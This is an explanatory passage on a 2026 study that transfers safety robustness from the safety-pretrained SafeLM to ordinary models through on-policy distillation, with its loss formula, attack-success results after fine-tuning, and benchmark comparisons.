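If robust safety required changes to a model's own pretraining, developers would have to start again with every model. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried to copy it from SafeLM to models with ordinary pretraining. SafeLM acted as the teacher. The student model wrote its own response to a prompt, and the teacher calculated which tokens it would have preferred at each position. Training then reduced the total difference between their predictions:

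*L* = E[ Σ *D*ₖₗ( *p*ₗ ‖ *q*ₗ ) ]

*p*ₗ is the student's set of probabilities for the token at position *l*, and *q*ₗ is the teacher's. Both depend on what the student has written so far, so the teacher can correct the student after it has begun a harmful answer, which ordinary SFT examples seldom cover. To save computation, the researchers compared only the tokens to which the student gave the highest probabilities.

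Shang and colleagues tested the method on SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with standard pretraining. After the models were fine-tuned on mathematics, the average attack success rate rose by 5.0 percentage points for the one that had learned from SafeLM and by 11.6 points for the one that had received only the usual safety post-training. They report that learning from SafeLM also made larger Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, more robust.

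The students kept more of their general ability than the teacher did. The 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 48.2% on three tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, while SafeLM averaged 27.4% after post-training. This casts doubt on the claim in *Safety Pretraining* that its method did not lower scores on standard benchmarks, although the two teams used different sets of tests.

The student's pretraining contained none of SafeLM's special documents, so a model can gain at least some of this robustness after pretraining. Part of the benefit may come from the extra training material, since the researchers took their prompts from the large collections of safety text used to pretrain SafeLM. But they report that the method needed both a safety-pretrained teacher and training on the student's own responses. If that holds for other models, the usual fragility of safety training may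 be due more to the examples and feedback developers use than to its coming after pretraining.
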